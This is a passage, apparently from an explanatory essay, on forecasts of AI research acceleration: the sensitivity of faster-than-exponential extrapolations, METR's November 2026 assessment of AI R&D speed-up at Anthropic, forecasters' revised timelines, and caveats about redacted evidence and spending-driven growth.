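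Faster-than-exponential forecasts are very sensitive to their assumptions. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant rate, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. With only a few years of noisy horizon estimates, it is hard to distinguish these two curves from each other or from a steady exponential.

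AI 2027's mistake about the pace in 2025 and 2026 also doesn't rule out an acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz, who reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. Task lengths therefore grew more slowly than the scenario predicted, but research may be accelerating sooner.

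Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in response. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, said it seemed the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warned that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates greatly.

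The evidence for these revisions is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration could fade when spending growth slows.

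As Mother Jones points out, the doubled pace is also measured on well-specified tests. To predict automated research from it, a forecaster has to assume that progress on those tests carries over to choosing research questions and judging results. METR's first attempts to measure such judgement directly came two weeks after the report on Anthropic, so there is no trend to extrapolate yet.
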